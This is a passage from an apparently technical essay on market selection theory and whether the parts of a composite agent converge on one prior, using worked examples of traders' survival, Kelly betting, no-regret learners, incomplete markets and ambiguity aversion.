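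However, it does depend on an opinion about the weights. If the weights follow Bayes' rule, the weighted sum favours the bet whatever the colour. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but differ over whether the colour should change how much Alice's enjoyment of cake counts. Neither owner thinks it should. Shifting weights describe what the two owners would sign in advance, but they don't measure how well the owners fare. When *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* describes such bets as best for everyone, "best" means best by each part's own expectations.

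The opposite view is that a bet between parts with concave utility only adds risk to the whole. Suppose the robot divides a hundred cakes and makes the same bet on each, starting every time from equal weights. If half the readings are red, Alice and Bob each get 1,500 units of utility instead of the 2,000 they would get from sharing. If 90 are red, Alice gets 2,700 and Bob 300. Their total is 3,000 however many readings are red, compared with 4,000 from sharing.

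The pillow example is a stronger case of the problem because it doesn't require either man to dislike risk. If Joe and Bob jointly owned a machine that made every change they both wanted, it would cut the pillow open and leave the pair $50 poorer for certain. Premise 2 rests on the idea that capable agents do not miss certain gains, such as the spare peppers in Soares's market, but here taking every bet the parts want guarantees them a joint loss.

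Defenders of the bets can answer that a total means little unless the agent can compare its parts' utilities, and an agent with no standpoint of its own would have no way to do that. The version of the belief-neutral criterion without fixed weights avoids such comparisons, but it has to choose a different alternative for each belief. If 90 of the hundred readings will be red, for example, the robot could give Alice 70 whole cakes and split the other 30. Alice would still get 2,700, and Bob would get 600 instead of 300. But nobody knows in advance that 90 will be red, and if the robot splits every cake instead, Alice loses 700 units that she was right to expect.

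Besides adding risk, the bet moves resources to whichever part predicts better. This can benefit every part if the winner uses the resources to make later decisions that the losers also care about. Brunnermeier and colleagues note a related benefit in markets, where the hope of winning bets gives traders an extra reason to gather information that others can use. But these benefits depend on what happens after the bet, so they do not show that both parts gain from the bet itself.

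### Which versions of the argument need the bets

If an agent quotes a single price for each ticket and those prices are coherent, it has one prior, though that prior could be as poor as the almanac's.

If the parts share a utility function, the agent can also accept every change they all want without relying on spurious gains. Suppose Ana and Ruth care only about the farm's crop, and each prefers a new policy by her own credences. Because they want the same thing, both would prefer the policy under Ana's credences, Ruth's, or any average of the two. Every unanimous improvement then meets both criteria. The argument that such an agent should act on a mixture of its parts' priors, and shift their weights as evidence arrives, does not depend on the contested premise.

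If the parts have different goals, the argument for a shared prior does need the gains from betting to be real. A robot that always splits the cake cannot be forced into a certain loss, and it can be described as maximising a fixed sum of its owners' utilities with a 50 per cent credence in red. It lacks only a bet that both owners want because they disagree. By Critch's theorem, a Pareto-optimal policy would include that bet, but someone who considers the gains from it spurious can deny that a capable agent must be Pareto-optimal in this sense.

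For such parts, the claim that influence concentrates in one of them has the same weakness if it is about what a capable agent ought to do. It can also be a prediction about parts that are free to trade without the whole agent's permission. Those parts will bet whenever each expects to gain, whether or not the gains are real, and Gilboa and colleagues take the huge volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people do the same. Which parts end up with the influence then depends on how the bets turn out.

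## Whether inaccurate parts lose all their influence

According to the market selection hypothesis, inaccurate predictors lose their wealth through trade. Premise 4 of the argument for one prior is the same claim applied to an agent: its inaccurate parts lose their influence through betting. The economists' hypothesis is true only under fairly strict conditions, and even then the predictor who ends up with the wealth may be wrong.

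### From firms to forecasters

The hypothesis began as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Critics objected that managers lack the information to do this. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that profitable firms survive and the rest disappear, however their managers make decisions. In 1953 Milton Friedman compared the process to natural selection, because firms that happen to act like profit-maximisers gain the resources to expand. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, note that Alchian's claim was weaker than Friedman's. It requires a firm only to beat its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

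Paul Cootner applied the idea to forecasts in 1964. If some traders consistently predicted share prices better than others, they would grow richer, their opinions would count for more, and prices would move towards their true values.

Formal models came much later. In 1992 Blume and Easley found that if all traders save by the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth eventually own everything. Without such traders, inaccurate ones could outlast accurate ones. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that accuracy does decide the outcome if traders choose how much to save and are equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, then proved more generally that in Pareto-optimal allocations of a bounded total, whether someone survives depends only on her beliefs and her discount factor,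 which measures her patience, and not on her attitude to risk.

### The survival index

Suppose two sisters, Ana and Ruth, live on a harvest that is the same size every year, and each year someone tosses a coin. Before the first toss, they can trade claims on grain to be delivered after any possible sequence of results. Each sister multiplies the value of next year's grain by her discount factor β, which lies between 0 and 1. The more grain she has, the less she values extra grain, and she would give almost anything for some if she had none.

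Competitive trade in this complete market leads to a Pareto-optimal division, which maximises a weighted sum of the sisters' expected utilities, as in Critch's theorem. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, use this fact to work out who survives. After any sequence of t tosses, moving a handful of grain from one sister to the other cannot raise the sum, so

w_A × β_A^t × P_A × u_A′ = w_R × β_R^t × P_R × u_R′.

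Here w is a sister's starting weight, P is the probability she gave in advance to the whole sequence, and u′ is her marginal utility, the value to her of a little more grain. Rearranging gives

u_R′ / u_A′ = (w_A / w_R) × (β_A / β_R)^t × (P_A / P_R).

Now take the logarithm of both sides and divide by t. The effect of the starting weights fades as t grows. The discount factors contribute ln β_A − ln β_R. The contribution of the probabilities depends on each sister's relative entropy, which measures how far her belief lies from the truth. If the true chance of heads is q and her credence is p, it is

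I(p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. By the law of large numbers, the probabilities contribute I(p_R) − I(p_A) in the long run. The log ratio therefore grows at an average rate of s_A − s_R per toss, where each sister's survival index is

s = ln β − I(p).

If Ana's index is higher, the ratio of marginal utilities grows without limit. Ana's own marginal utility can't fall to zero, because the harvest limits how much she can eat. Ruth's must therefore rise without limit, which means that her share of the grain shrinks towards nothing. With more than two traders, everyone whose index is below the highest vanishes. (The next section deals with ties.)

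Blume and Easley also give a more intuitive reason. Someone who is certain that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time considers an endless series with 30 per cent heads impossible. She would sell all the grain due to her in such a series for more grain in the series she considers possible. In a complete market she can do so, and she then has nothing if a series with 30 per cent heads occurs.

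### Two wrong beliefs about a fair coin

Suppose the coin is fair, but Ana thinks the chance of heads is 60 per cent and Ruth thinks it is 30 per cent. They are equally patient, have logarithmic utility and start with equal wealth. Ana's relative entropy is ½ ln(0.25/0.24), or 0.020, and Ruth's is ½ ln(0.25/0.21), or 0.087. The logarithm of the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ruth's therefore grows by about 0.067 a toss on average. After 100 tosses it is typically about 6.7, which means Ana has roughly 800 times as much wealth as Ruth.

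| Tosses | Ana's lead if half are heads | Chance that Ruth is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 1 | 38% |
| 100 | 800 to 1 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10²⁹ to 1 | 0.04% |

Luck matters for a long time. If only 44 of the first 100 tosses are heads, Ruth is more than twice as rich as Ana, although Ruth's belief is much less accurate.

The sisters' caution slows the process but doesn't change the result. If both had the more cautious utility function with η = 2, Ana's typical lead after 100 tosses would be √800 to 1, or about 28 to 1.

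Large numbers don't protect inaccurate traders either. In 1991 Bradford De Long and colleagues argued that most overconfident traders fail but a lucky few do well enough for the group to survive. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and bets on it pay even money. An overconfident bettor puts 90p of every pound on heads and 10p on tails. Her expected wealth grows by 16 per cent a toss, compared with 4 per cent for an accurate bettor who divides her money 60 to 40. But after ten tosses with six heads, the overconfident bettor's pound has become 5p and the accurate bettor's has become £1.22. The high average comes from a few long winning streaks, and in any finite group these eventually end. Blume and Easley show that arguments like De Long's work only if the number of traders becomes infinite before any time passes.

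### A market no wiser than its fittest trader

Once Ruth has lost almost everything, a ticket that pays £1 on heads costs about 60p, although the coin is fair. The price is wrong because selection can only shift influence among beliefs already present, and Ana's is the less inaccurate of the two.

The price was closer to the ticket's true value at the start, when the sisters had equal wealth. Their errors partly cancelled out, and the ticket cost 45p, only 5p from its true value. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish markets that balance different beliefs from markets that select among them. In this example, selection undoes the balancing. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies this as a general problem with models of market selection, in which the most accurate trader takes over and the benefit of opposite errors disappears.

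If the farm always kept its credence at 45 per cent, it would forecast better in the long run than the market does. Like the almanac's prior, this constant credence would be safe from a Dutch book, but there would generally be some change to it that both sisters expected to be an improvement. If the farm made every such change, its forecast would end up worse than it started.

### Patience can outweigh accuracy

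The survival index combines a discount factor with an error, so a higher discount factor can make up for a larger error. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.90 and Ruth's is 0.98. With logarithmic utility, Ana consumes 10 per cent of her wealth each year and Ruth consumes 2 per cent. Ana's index is −0.126 and Ruth's is −0.107, so Ana vanishes and the price of the ticket moves to 30p. If Ruth's discount factor were 0.99, she would outlast even a sister who knew that the coin was fair but had a discount factor of 0.90.

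Attitudes to risk can matter too if the harvest grows without limit. Blume and Easley show that for a standard family of utility functions, each trader's index then gains a term equal to (1 − η) times the growth rate. Suppose the sisters are equally patient and the harvest grows by 3 per cent a year. If Ana's η is 4 and Ruth's is 1, Ana's index falls by about 0.09, which more than cancels her advantage in accuracy. This happens because a person whose marginal utility falls quickly has less reason to save for a time when everyone will be richer. The effect has little to do with risk, since it would occur even if the future were certain.

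### Why open-minded learners lose

So far, the sisters have never changed their minds about the coin. Suppose instead that they are Bayesians learning about the weather. Each day is dry, showery or stormy, with fixed chances that neither sister knows. Showers and storms are in fact equally common. Ana assumed this from the start, so she only has to learn how common dry days are. Ruth didn't assume this, so she has two numbers to learn.

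Both sisters eventually learn the true chances. But each extra number a Bayesian has to estimate lowers the logarithm of her wealth by about ½ ln t after t days, according to a statistical result that Blume and Easley apply to markets. Ruth's wealth therefore falls relative to Ana's roughly as 1/√t, halving each time the number of days quadruples. Her share of their combined wealth approaches zero, even though her forecasts become as good as Ana's.

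Merging opinions can stop one part from taking all the influence, but only if they merge fast enough. If two Bayesians each start with a finite list of theories that includes the truth, their remaining disagreements are so small that neither ever loses more than a limited fraction of her wealth to the other. Ruth's list is infinite. She also gives zero probability to showers and storms being exactly equally common, while Ana is certain that they are, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply.

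Ana's assumption helps her only because it is true. If storms were slightly rarer than showers, she would lose a small amount to Ruth every day until Ruth owned everything.

### Parts that copy and parts that abstain

Instead of learning for itself, a part might copy whichever part has the most influence. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari 2017) shows that this strategy can lose a part all its influence. Suppose Ana thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and Ruth thinks 40 per cent, so they are equally inaccurate and keep overtaking each other. Ben always uses the leader's credence. Whenever the lead passes from Ana to Ruth, he makes one last bet with Ana's credence and loses it, and he then shares Ruth's losses as Ana catches up. By the time Ana and Ruth are level again, Ben has a third less money relative to each of them. Since the lead changes infinitely often,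 his share of the money shrinks towards zero.

Comparing Ben with one sister at a time, as earlier theorems did, does not reliably show whether he loses all his influence. Massari instead compares each trader with all the traders together. Among equally patient traders, a trader loses all influence exactly when her forecasts do worse than those of a Bayesian who started with some credence in every trader's theory.

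Refusing to bet is safer than copying. Scott Condie (2008), whose work Blume and Easley describe, studied traders with imprecise credences who judge each option by its lowest expected utility. If the total harvest is certain, such traders can survive alongside accurate rivals by taking no risks. If the harvest is risky and the truth lies strictly inside their range of credences, they vanish. In both cases, they do not affect prices in the long run. A part with imprecise credences may therefore keep its share of the resources without influencing the credences implied by market prices.

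### Regret and survival

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare Bayesians with no-regret learners, which are common in computer science. Regret measures how much better a learner could have done with hindsight. In their market of Kelly bettors, it is the learner's total log loss minus that of the best single credence for the whole series. If 70 of 100 tosses land heads, that credence is 70 per cent. A no-regret learner uses a method that guarantees that her average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if the outcomes follow no fixed probabilities.

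The best credence in hindsight is the same for everyone, so it cancels when one compares two bettors. After any number of rounds,

ln(Ana's wealth / Ruth's wealth) = Ruth's regret − Ana's regret + a constant,

where the constant depends on their starting wealth. Ana therefore survives only if her regret stays within a fixed distance of every rival's. (Easley and colleagues count a trader as surviving only if her share stays above some positive level, whereas Blume and Easley's definition lets it dip towards zero as long as it keeps recovering.)

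Even someone who knows the true chance of heads has an expected regret of about 0.5, because the best credence in hindsight fits the random variation in the particular series of tosses. A Bayesian with a finite list of theories does almost as well as this person if the list includes the truth, just as a market of Kelly bettors does almost as well as its best member.

The regret of good no-regret methods typically grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Computer scientists usually count this as a success because the average regret per round goes to zero, but it leads to ruin against a Bayesian whose regret stops growing. One standard no-regret method is identical to a Bayesian who begins by treating every possible chance as equally likely, so it loses for the same reason that Ruth lost by keeping an open mind about the weather.

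### How small errors can be fatal

The Bayesian loses her advantage if her list omits the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the sisters' aunt Meg divides her credence between Ana's 60 per cent and Ruth's 30 per cent. An equal mixture would give 45 per cent, but as evidence accumulates Meg becomes almost certain of 60 per cent. She then loses about 0.02 a toss, so her regret grows in proportion to the number of tosses, and any no-regret learner eventually takes all her money.

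Easley and colleagues estimate how long such a trader can keep half the wealth. If her credence is wrong by ε, she loses about 2ε² a round, so she lasts on the order of 1/ε² rounds against a perfect Bayesian. Reducing the error from 10 percentage points to 1 makes her last about a hundred times longer. She can also last longer against a rival that learns more slowly. The bound is of order 1/ε³ if the rival's regret grows logarithmically and 1/ε⁴ if it grows with the square root of time.

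A learner can also lose all her influence through random mistakes in updating, even if the true theory is on her list and her mistakes average out to zero. In the model, she gives new evidence slightly too much weight in some rounds and slightly too little in others, and makes the opposite error in weighting her previous opinion. If the errors are 10 per cent, one error in each direction multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.9 and 1.1, which leaves 99 per cent of it. Old evidence therefore gradually fades, and she never settles on the true theory. She eventually loses all her influence to any learner who does settle on it.

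The theorem covers errors of any size, but "eventually" can mean a very long time. With errors of 10 per cent, old evidence loses half its weight in about 140 rounds. With errors of 1 per cent, this takes about 14,000 rounds, and a learner with that much evidence would be close to certain of the true theory most of the time.

### Simulated contests between learners

Easley and colleagues ran several contests in which one of two outcomes had a true chance of 70 per cent. In the first, a Bayesian considered chances of 80, 90 and 30 per cent. Her rival considered 70, 90 and 30 per cent and used a no-regret method called UCB, which favours the option with the best record but keeps trying the others. Both started with the same wealth. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, because she quickly settled on 80 per cent while her rival was still experimenting.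 The contest ran for a million rounds, and during the second half the rival held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

In another contest, two Bayesians both had the truth on their lists of theories. One considered 80, 70 and 60 per cent, and the other added 50 per cent. Each began by treating her theories as equally likely, so the first gave the truth a credence of one third and the second gave it one quarter. Both survived, but the one with the shorter list stayed ahead permanently, because their long-run wealth is proportional to those initial credences. They end with about 57 and 43 per cent of the wealth. When two UCB learners used the same lists, the early advantage of the shorter list wore off. When a Bayesian faced a UCB learner with an identical list that included the truth, the Bayesian took over the market.

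### Keeping weak hypotheses alive

A Bayesian who has become nearly certain of a theory is slow to notice when the world changes. Suppose she considers only two theories, that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads or that it has a 40 per cent chance. If the coin lands heads in 60 per cent of 1,000 tosses, her odds on the first theory reach about e⁸¹ to 1. If someone then swaps it for a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time, she needs about another 1,000 tosses to return to even odds.

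As a remedy, Easley and colleagues propose that the learner add 1/t² to the weight of every theory after the update in round t, then rescale the weights to sum to one. After 1,000 tosses, the weaker theory still has a weight of at least roughly one in a million, and she reaches even odds within about 170 tosses of the swap. If the coin never changes, the additions shrink fast enough that, with high probability, her regret stays below a fixed limit. If it changes a fixed number of times among the theories on her list, her regret grows only logarithmically.

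This does not help a learner whose list omits the truth. The researchers suggest that she run a no-regret method alongside the Bayesian one and switch to it permanently if the Bayesian method falls far enough behind.

Adding to the weights produces the same forecasts that an ordinary Bayesian with a different prior would make. This Bayesian thinks that after each round there is a small and shrinking chance that someone has replaced the coin with one chosen at random from her list. Blume and Easley prove more generally that any rule for forecasting the next outcome from the record so far matches some prior over whole sequences.

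A composite agent could imitate this method by giving each part a small grant of influence after every round. Weak parts could then recover if circumstances changed. But if every part were certain that the coin could never be swapped, they could all expect to do better by agreeing to abolish the grants. Critch's formula also leaves out the grants, since no part's prior allows for a swap.

### From traders to the parts of one agent

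Blume and Easley's theorem concerns Pareto-optimal allocations, so it applies whether the agent has an internal market or a designer who wrote Critch's formula into its policy. An internal market with only two parts may not reach a Pareto-optimal allocation if the parts consider how their own bets affect the price. The theorem also requires the total at stake to be bounded, which is true when the parts bet influence, since their weights always sum to one.

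Separate discount factors carry over less well from traders to the parts of an agent. Traders have them because each decides how much of her own wealth to consume, whereas a part does not normally use up its influence by exercising it. If all the parts discount the future at the agent's rate, ln β is the same for each, and only accuracy determines which parts keep their influence. If each part has its own rate, an impatient part can lose its influence to a patient part that predicts worse.

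How much a part loses when its weight falls to zero also depends on whether the other parts share its goals. If both sisters want only a good crop, the farm stops using Ruth's forecasts but still serves her goal. If they want different things, it stops serving her goal too.

The theorems also assume that outcomes repeatedly test the same beliefs, that traders can trade claims on every outcome, and that they cannot influence the results. But the parts of an agent may disagree about a single event or a question that nobody can settle, and some may be able to affect the outcomes they bet on.

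Even when all the assumptions hold, a part's share can shrink toward zero but never reach it, so a part with almost no influence left could still change the outcome of a very close decision.

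## When several priors survive

The survival index determines who keeps her influence only if one trader's index is higher than everyone else's. If two traders tie for the highest, neither loses influence to the other on average, and they can keep betting forever without a final winner. Disagreement can also last without a tie if some claims are not for sale, if bets are costly, or if a trader's mistakes lead her to save more.

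### Two equally inaccurate sisters

Suppose the coin is fair, but Ana thinks the chance of heads is 60 per cent and Ruth thinks it is 40 per cent. They are equally patient, have logarithmic utility and start with equal wealth. Each head multiplies the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ruth's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. The logarithm of the ratio therefore moves up or down by 0.41 with equal chances, and such a random walk passes every level infinitely often. At some point Ana will own more than 99.9 per cent of the wealth, later Ruth will, and they will keep alternating in this way.

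Near-total ownership also becomes the normal state of affairs, because 12 more heads than tails are enough to give Ana over 99 per cent.

| Tosses | Chance that one sister has over 99% of the wealth |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

A £1 ticket on heads costs 40p plus 20p times Ana's share of the wealth. After many tosses the price is usually close to 40p or 60p. It is close to 50p, the ticket's true value, only when the sisters have nearly equal wealth. A single Bayesian who began with equal credence in the two theories would likewise spend most of her time almost certain of one false theory and occasionally switch to the other.

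The switches can be very far apart. By the arcsine law, after any large number of tosses there is a 41 per cent chance that one sister has led for at least nine tenths of the time. Someone who watched for years could easily conclude that selection had finished. Blume and Easley state in *The Market Organism*, an incomplete draft, that the fraction of time for which each such trader owns nearly everything settles down in the long run. For the sisters, the arcsine law implies that this fraction never settles.

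A small change in the true chance of heads would also break an exact tie. If the chance were 50.1 per cent, Ana would eventually take everything. But she would need about a million tosses to have a 98 per cent chance of being ahead, so a near-tie can look like a tie for a very long time.

### Beliefs at the edge and beliefs in the middle

Suppose Aunt Meg joins the market and knows that the coin is fair. The sisters' discount factor is 0.98 and Meg's is about 0.96, just low enough to cancel her advantage in accuracy. All three now have the same survival index. If they start with equal wealth and there have been D more heads than tails, their wealth is in the ratio

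Ana : Meg : Ruth = 1.5^(D/2) : 1 : 1.5^(−D/2).

When D is zero, each has a third. When D is 20, Ana has 58 times as much as Meg, and when D is −20, Ruth has 58 times as much as Meg. Whichever way the coin runs, Ana or Ruth pulls ahead of Meg. Meg's share returns to a third infinitely often, but the fraction of the time in which she has more than, say, 1 per cent shrinks to zero. Blume and Easley call such a survivor negligible.

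Their theorems extend this to more outcomes. The theorems represent each trader's beliefs as a point whose coordinates are the logarithms of the ratios between her probabilities, and use the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Some run of luck would favour a trader at a corner of this shape over everyone else. If a trader is inside the shape, every run of luck favours somebody else more, so she has a sizeable share only when the outcomes have occurred about as often as their true chances imply.

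How often that happens depends on the number of outcomes. With two outcomes, such as heads and tails, one number describes the luck so far, because an excess of heads is an equal shortage of tails. Three outcomes need two numbers, and four need three. These numbers follow a random walk, which keeps returning near its starting point in one or two dimensions but eventually leaves for good in three.

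| Position among equally fit traders | Two or three outcomes | Four outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| At a corner | Survives, sometimes owning almost everything | Survives, sometimes owning almost everything |
| On the boundary between corners | Survives but is negligible | Survives but is negligible |
| Inside | Survives but is negligible | Vanishes |

With four kinds of weather, a trader in Meg's position would lose all her influence, even though her index was as high as anyone's and only she knew the true chances. A high enough index is necessary for survival but not sufficient, and among equally fit traders, moderate beliefs are a disadvantage.

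### Prices that never find the truth

With logarithmic utility and equal patience, the price is an average of the survivors' beliefs, so it always stays within their range. Suppose dry, showery and stormy weeks are equally common. Ana gives 60 per cent to dry and 20 per cent to each of the others, while Ruth gives 60 per cent to showery and 20 per cent to each of the others. They are equally inaccurate, and both survive. Because both give storms 20 per cent, a ticket that pays £1 in a stormy week always costs 20p, so even its average price over time is below the 33p it is worth.

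If their cousin Ben joins them and gives stormy 60 per cent, the three sets of beliefs surround the true probabilities, and the average price over a long period could at least come close to the truth. But if he gives stormy 59 per cent and each of the other two kinds of weather 20.5, he is slightly more accurate than the sisters and ends up owning everything. The price of a storm ticket then goes to 59p, which is wrong by 26p, whereas without him it was wrong by 13p.

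### Claims that nobody can trade

Ana can take wealth from Ruth only by betting against her, so a mistake that Ruth never has to bet on costs her nothing. Suppose the sisters can trade safe claims and tickets on dry weather, but nothing that pays differently in showers than in storms, and Ruth's income is the same in either kind of rain. She would buy the same tickets at the same prices whether she thought storms were common or rare.

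Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show how general this is. In a market with S outcomes, the price of each claim gives one equation that a trader's probabilities must satisfy. If there are S independent claims, only one set of probabilities fits her behaviour. If there are fewer, many sets can fit, and some of them stay a fixed distance from the truth at every step, so they never merge with it. In an earlier version, Coury and Sciubba (2006) point out that the probabilities must also sum to one, which takes up some of the freedom, so only two or more missing claims guarantee the result. (One is enough in Ruth's case because her income is the same in both kinds of wet weather.)

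Beliefs of this kind survive because they don't affect behavior. Ruth acts exactly as she would if she knew the truth about storms. Coury and Sciubba's other result is more damaging to the market selection hypothesis, because it concerns a trader whose mistake affects prices and who is less patient than her accurate rival.

A small example shows how she can survive. Each sister receives two tonnes of grain in a good year and one in a poor year. They cannot store grain, and can trade only promises to deliver a tonne next year, whatever the weather. Good and poor years are equally common. Ana knows this and has a discount factor of 0.96. Ruth has a discount factor of 0.90 but thinks poor years occur 60 per cent of the time. With logarithmic utility, both value the promise at 1.44 tonnes in a good year and 0.72 tonnes in a poor one, because Ruth's pessimism offsets her lower discount factor.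 The sisters therefore never trade, and each lives on her own grain forever. In a complete market, Ruth's consumption would fall towards zero, since her index is −0.126 and Ana's is −0.041. If Ruth learned the true chances, she would value the promise less than Ana does and start to borrow.

Now suppose Ruth is as patient as Ana and keeps her mistaken fear. She then values the promise more than Ana does, so she lends to Ana and grows richer. Saving to protect against bad times is called precautionary saving. Timothy Cogley, Thomas Sargent and Viktor Tsyrennikov studied an economy in which traders who disagree trade bonds instead of betting on particular events. Rieger (2018) reports in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* that, in their numerical examples, less informed traders can survive and may even dominate, because better informed traders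 lack the claims needed to exploit them.

Excessive optimism can have the same effect. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an optimist saves too much and comes to dominate the market. Suppose each sister can only sow her own corn, which multiplies by 1.21 in a good year and 0.81 in a poor one, and neither can bet on the weather. Both have a discount factor of 0.96 and a less cautious utility function than a Kelly bettor's, with η = ½. Ana, who knows that good and poor years are equally likely, sows 92 per cent of her corn. Ruth thinks 60 per cent of years are good and sows 96 per cent. Their corn grows equally well, so Ruth gains 4 per cent on Ana every year and is about 50 times as rich after a century. Ruth survives in the sense that she holds most of the corn, but by the true probabilities she would have lived better by eating more of it.

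*Survival with Ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2012) describes work by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which even a trader with correct beliefs can vanish in such markets, and other cases in which each trader's consumption approaches zero infinitely often.

The examples about saving, like differences in patience, matter for an agent only if its parts have budgets they use up. The example about storms is harder to rule out, because a part can be permanently wrong about anything its bets do not cover, whatever the parts bet with.

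### Preferences that separate risk from time

The standard utility functions use one number, η, for two different attitudes. A person with a high η dislikes both risk and consuming much more in some years than in others. Recursive preferences allow these attitudes to vary independently. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution then measures the second attitude, and is high if a person readily postpones consumption when her savings earn a good return.

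Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, analyses a complete market with two such types of trader. If risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity, then for broad ranges of plausible parameter values either both types survive or the less accurate one takes over.

Whether both can survive depends on what happens to each trader when she is nearly ruined. Suppose the harvest is constant, and both sisters have a discount factor of 0.95 and take risks as a Kelly bettor would. Ana knows that the coin is fair and owns almost everything, so tickets on heads cost 50p. Ruth is 60 per cent sure of heads and believes she is getting excellent odds. With an elasticity of 1, she would save 95 per cent of her wealth whatever the odds, and her bad bets would cost her 2 per cent a year relative to Ana. With an elasticity of 3, she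 saves 99 per cent because the odds look so good to her. The extra saving outweighs her betting losses, and she gains about 2 per cent a year on Ana.

If Ruth owned almost everything instead, heads tickets would cost 60p and Ana would see them as a bargain. She would save more and also bet better, gaining about 6 per cent a year. Each sister recovers whenever she becomes poor enough, so neither vanishes. This holds for any elasticity above about 2, as long as the sisters do not want to save everything. Unlike in the tie, their errors do not have to balance exactly.

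With other preferences, each trader has a positive probability of eventually dominating, according to the 2011 version of Borovička's paper. Rieger adds a limit on borrowing and finds in simulations that traders without rational expectations still survive. When nobody can borrow, the elasticity no longer affects who holds the wealth.

### Sets of priors against sharp ones

Condie's cautious traders have sets of priors and judge each option by its lowest expected utility. Beker (2016), in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, gives two conditions that such a trader must meet to survive alongside a sharp trader with correct beliefs:

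- the true probabilities lie in the interior of her set of priors;
- she is completely insured, so nothing she cares about depends on the outcome.

A risky total harvest almost surely drives her out, given a technical condition on her priors, as Condie's *Living with ambiguity* (2008) proves.

Suppose Ruth's credence in heads runs from 30 to 70 per cent, while Ana knows that the coin is fair and owns most of the wealth. If the harvest is constant, tickets cost 50p, and Ruth buys none and keeps her share of the wealth. Now suppose each head raises the total harvest by 20 per cent and each tail lowers it by 20 per cent. Grain is scarcer after a tail, so a heads ticket costs 40 per cent as much as safe grain. Ruth still chooses a safe holding, because 40 lies within her range. With logarithmic utility, a trader with a sharp credence of 40 per cent in heads would choose the same holding. Ruth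 is in effect paying Ana to carry the risk, and she falls behind by about 2 per cent a year, even though her range is centred on the true probability.

When the parts of an agent bet influence, their total influence is certain, so an imprecise part can keep its weight by refusing to bet, provided its range contains the truth. If Ruth's range ran from 55 to 80 per cent, she would buy heads tickets at 50p and lose.

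Guerdjikova and Sciubba study a less extreme kind of caution. Their trader has several theories and a probability for each, and dislikes prospects whose value depends on which theory is right. If theory n has probability μ_n and gives her future an expected utility of V_n, she values the future at

φ⁻¹(μ_1φ(V_1) + μ_2φ(V_2) + …).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, she is averse to ambiguity. The fate of such a trader, facing a sharp rival with correct beliefs and the same discount factor, depends on the circumstances:

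| Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|
| One theory is true throughout, so traders can learn it, and her prior does not exclude it | She survives without affecting long-run prices |
| The true theory is drawn afresh each period, she knows the chances, and the total is certain | She survives without affecting long-run prices |
| As above, but the total is risky, and her aversion to ambiguity stays constant or rises as she gets better off | She does not survive for certain |
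| As above, but the total is risky, and her aversion falls as she gets better off, with −φ‴/φ″ at least twice −φ″/φ′ | She survives, and her sharp rival vanishes |

The third row follows the 2012 paper, which proves that the ambiguity-averse trader vanishes with positive probability when the two traders are otherwise alike. If her aversion rises, the result also requires φ″ to be decreasing. *Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2015) is the published version, and the fourth row gives its theorem as Beker states it. The condition holds for φ(V) = ln V and for φ(V) = V^a with a between 0 and 1.

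An example shows why the last result does not favour imprecise credences. Suppose nature chooses before each toss between a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads and one with a 30 per cent chance, so that heads has a 50 per cent chance overall. Ruth's future is worth 12 under the first theory and 8 under the second, and φ is the logarithm. The formula makes her act as if the second theory had a probability of 60 per cent, and so heads a probability of 46 per cent. On its own, that error would cost her about 0.3 per cent a period. But ambiguity also makes her save as if her discount factor were 2 per cent higher, which more than compensates.

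Ruth therefore drives out her accurate rival by saving more, even though her forecasts are in effect worse. She is not strictly imprecise either, because her probabilities for the theories combine into a single credence in heads. Parts that do not save influence cannot win this way.

### What a costly bet leaves standing

Suppose Ana is 52 per cent sure of heads and Ruth 48 per cent, and each must pay a broker 3p to trade a £1 ticket. Together they expect to gain 4p from the bet but would pay 6p in fees, so they do not bet. Any disagreement of less than 6 percentage points can last indefinitely, since neither sister loses anything by it. Inside an agent, the effort of agreeing on terms and checking who won might take the place of the broker's fee.

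A fixed fee protects losers in another way. Suppose Ana owns nearly everything and is 60 per cent sure of heads, while Ruth is 40 per cent sure and has logarithmic utility. If each bet costs Ruth a flat 10p, betting is no longer worthwhile for her once she has less than about £1.30, so she stops and keeps what is left.

Obstacles to betting may be worth having if the gains from betting are not real. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank financial markets when people's beliefs differ, and uses it to assess restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs.

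Costs that fall more heavily on some traders could also preserve a mixture. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, models disciplined and impulsive traders, each of whom does better when the other kind is common. With one choice of costs and benefits, the market always settles at 37.5 per cent disciplined traders. Making disciplined trading cheaper, for instance through AI, raises that share, but impulsive traders disappear only if the cost falls past a threshold. A cost that falls equally on both kinds doesn't change the share. This is weak evidence about betting, because Zhang assumes how each kind's success depends on the other's numbers rather than deriving it from prices or beliefs, which the model doesn't contain.

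### Luck in a very large market

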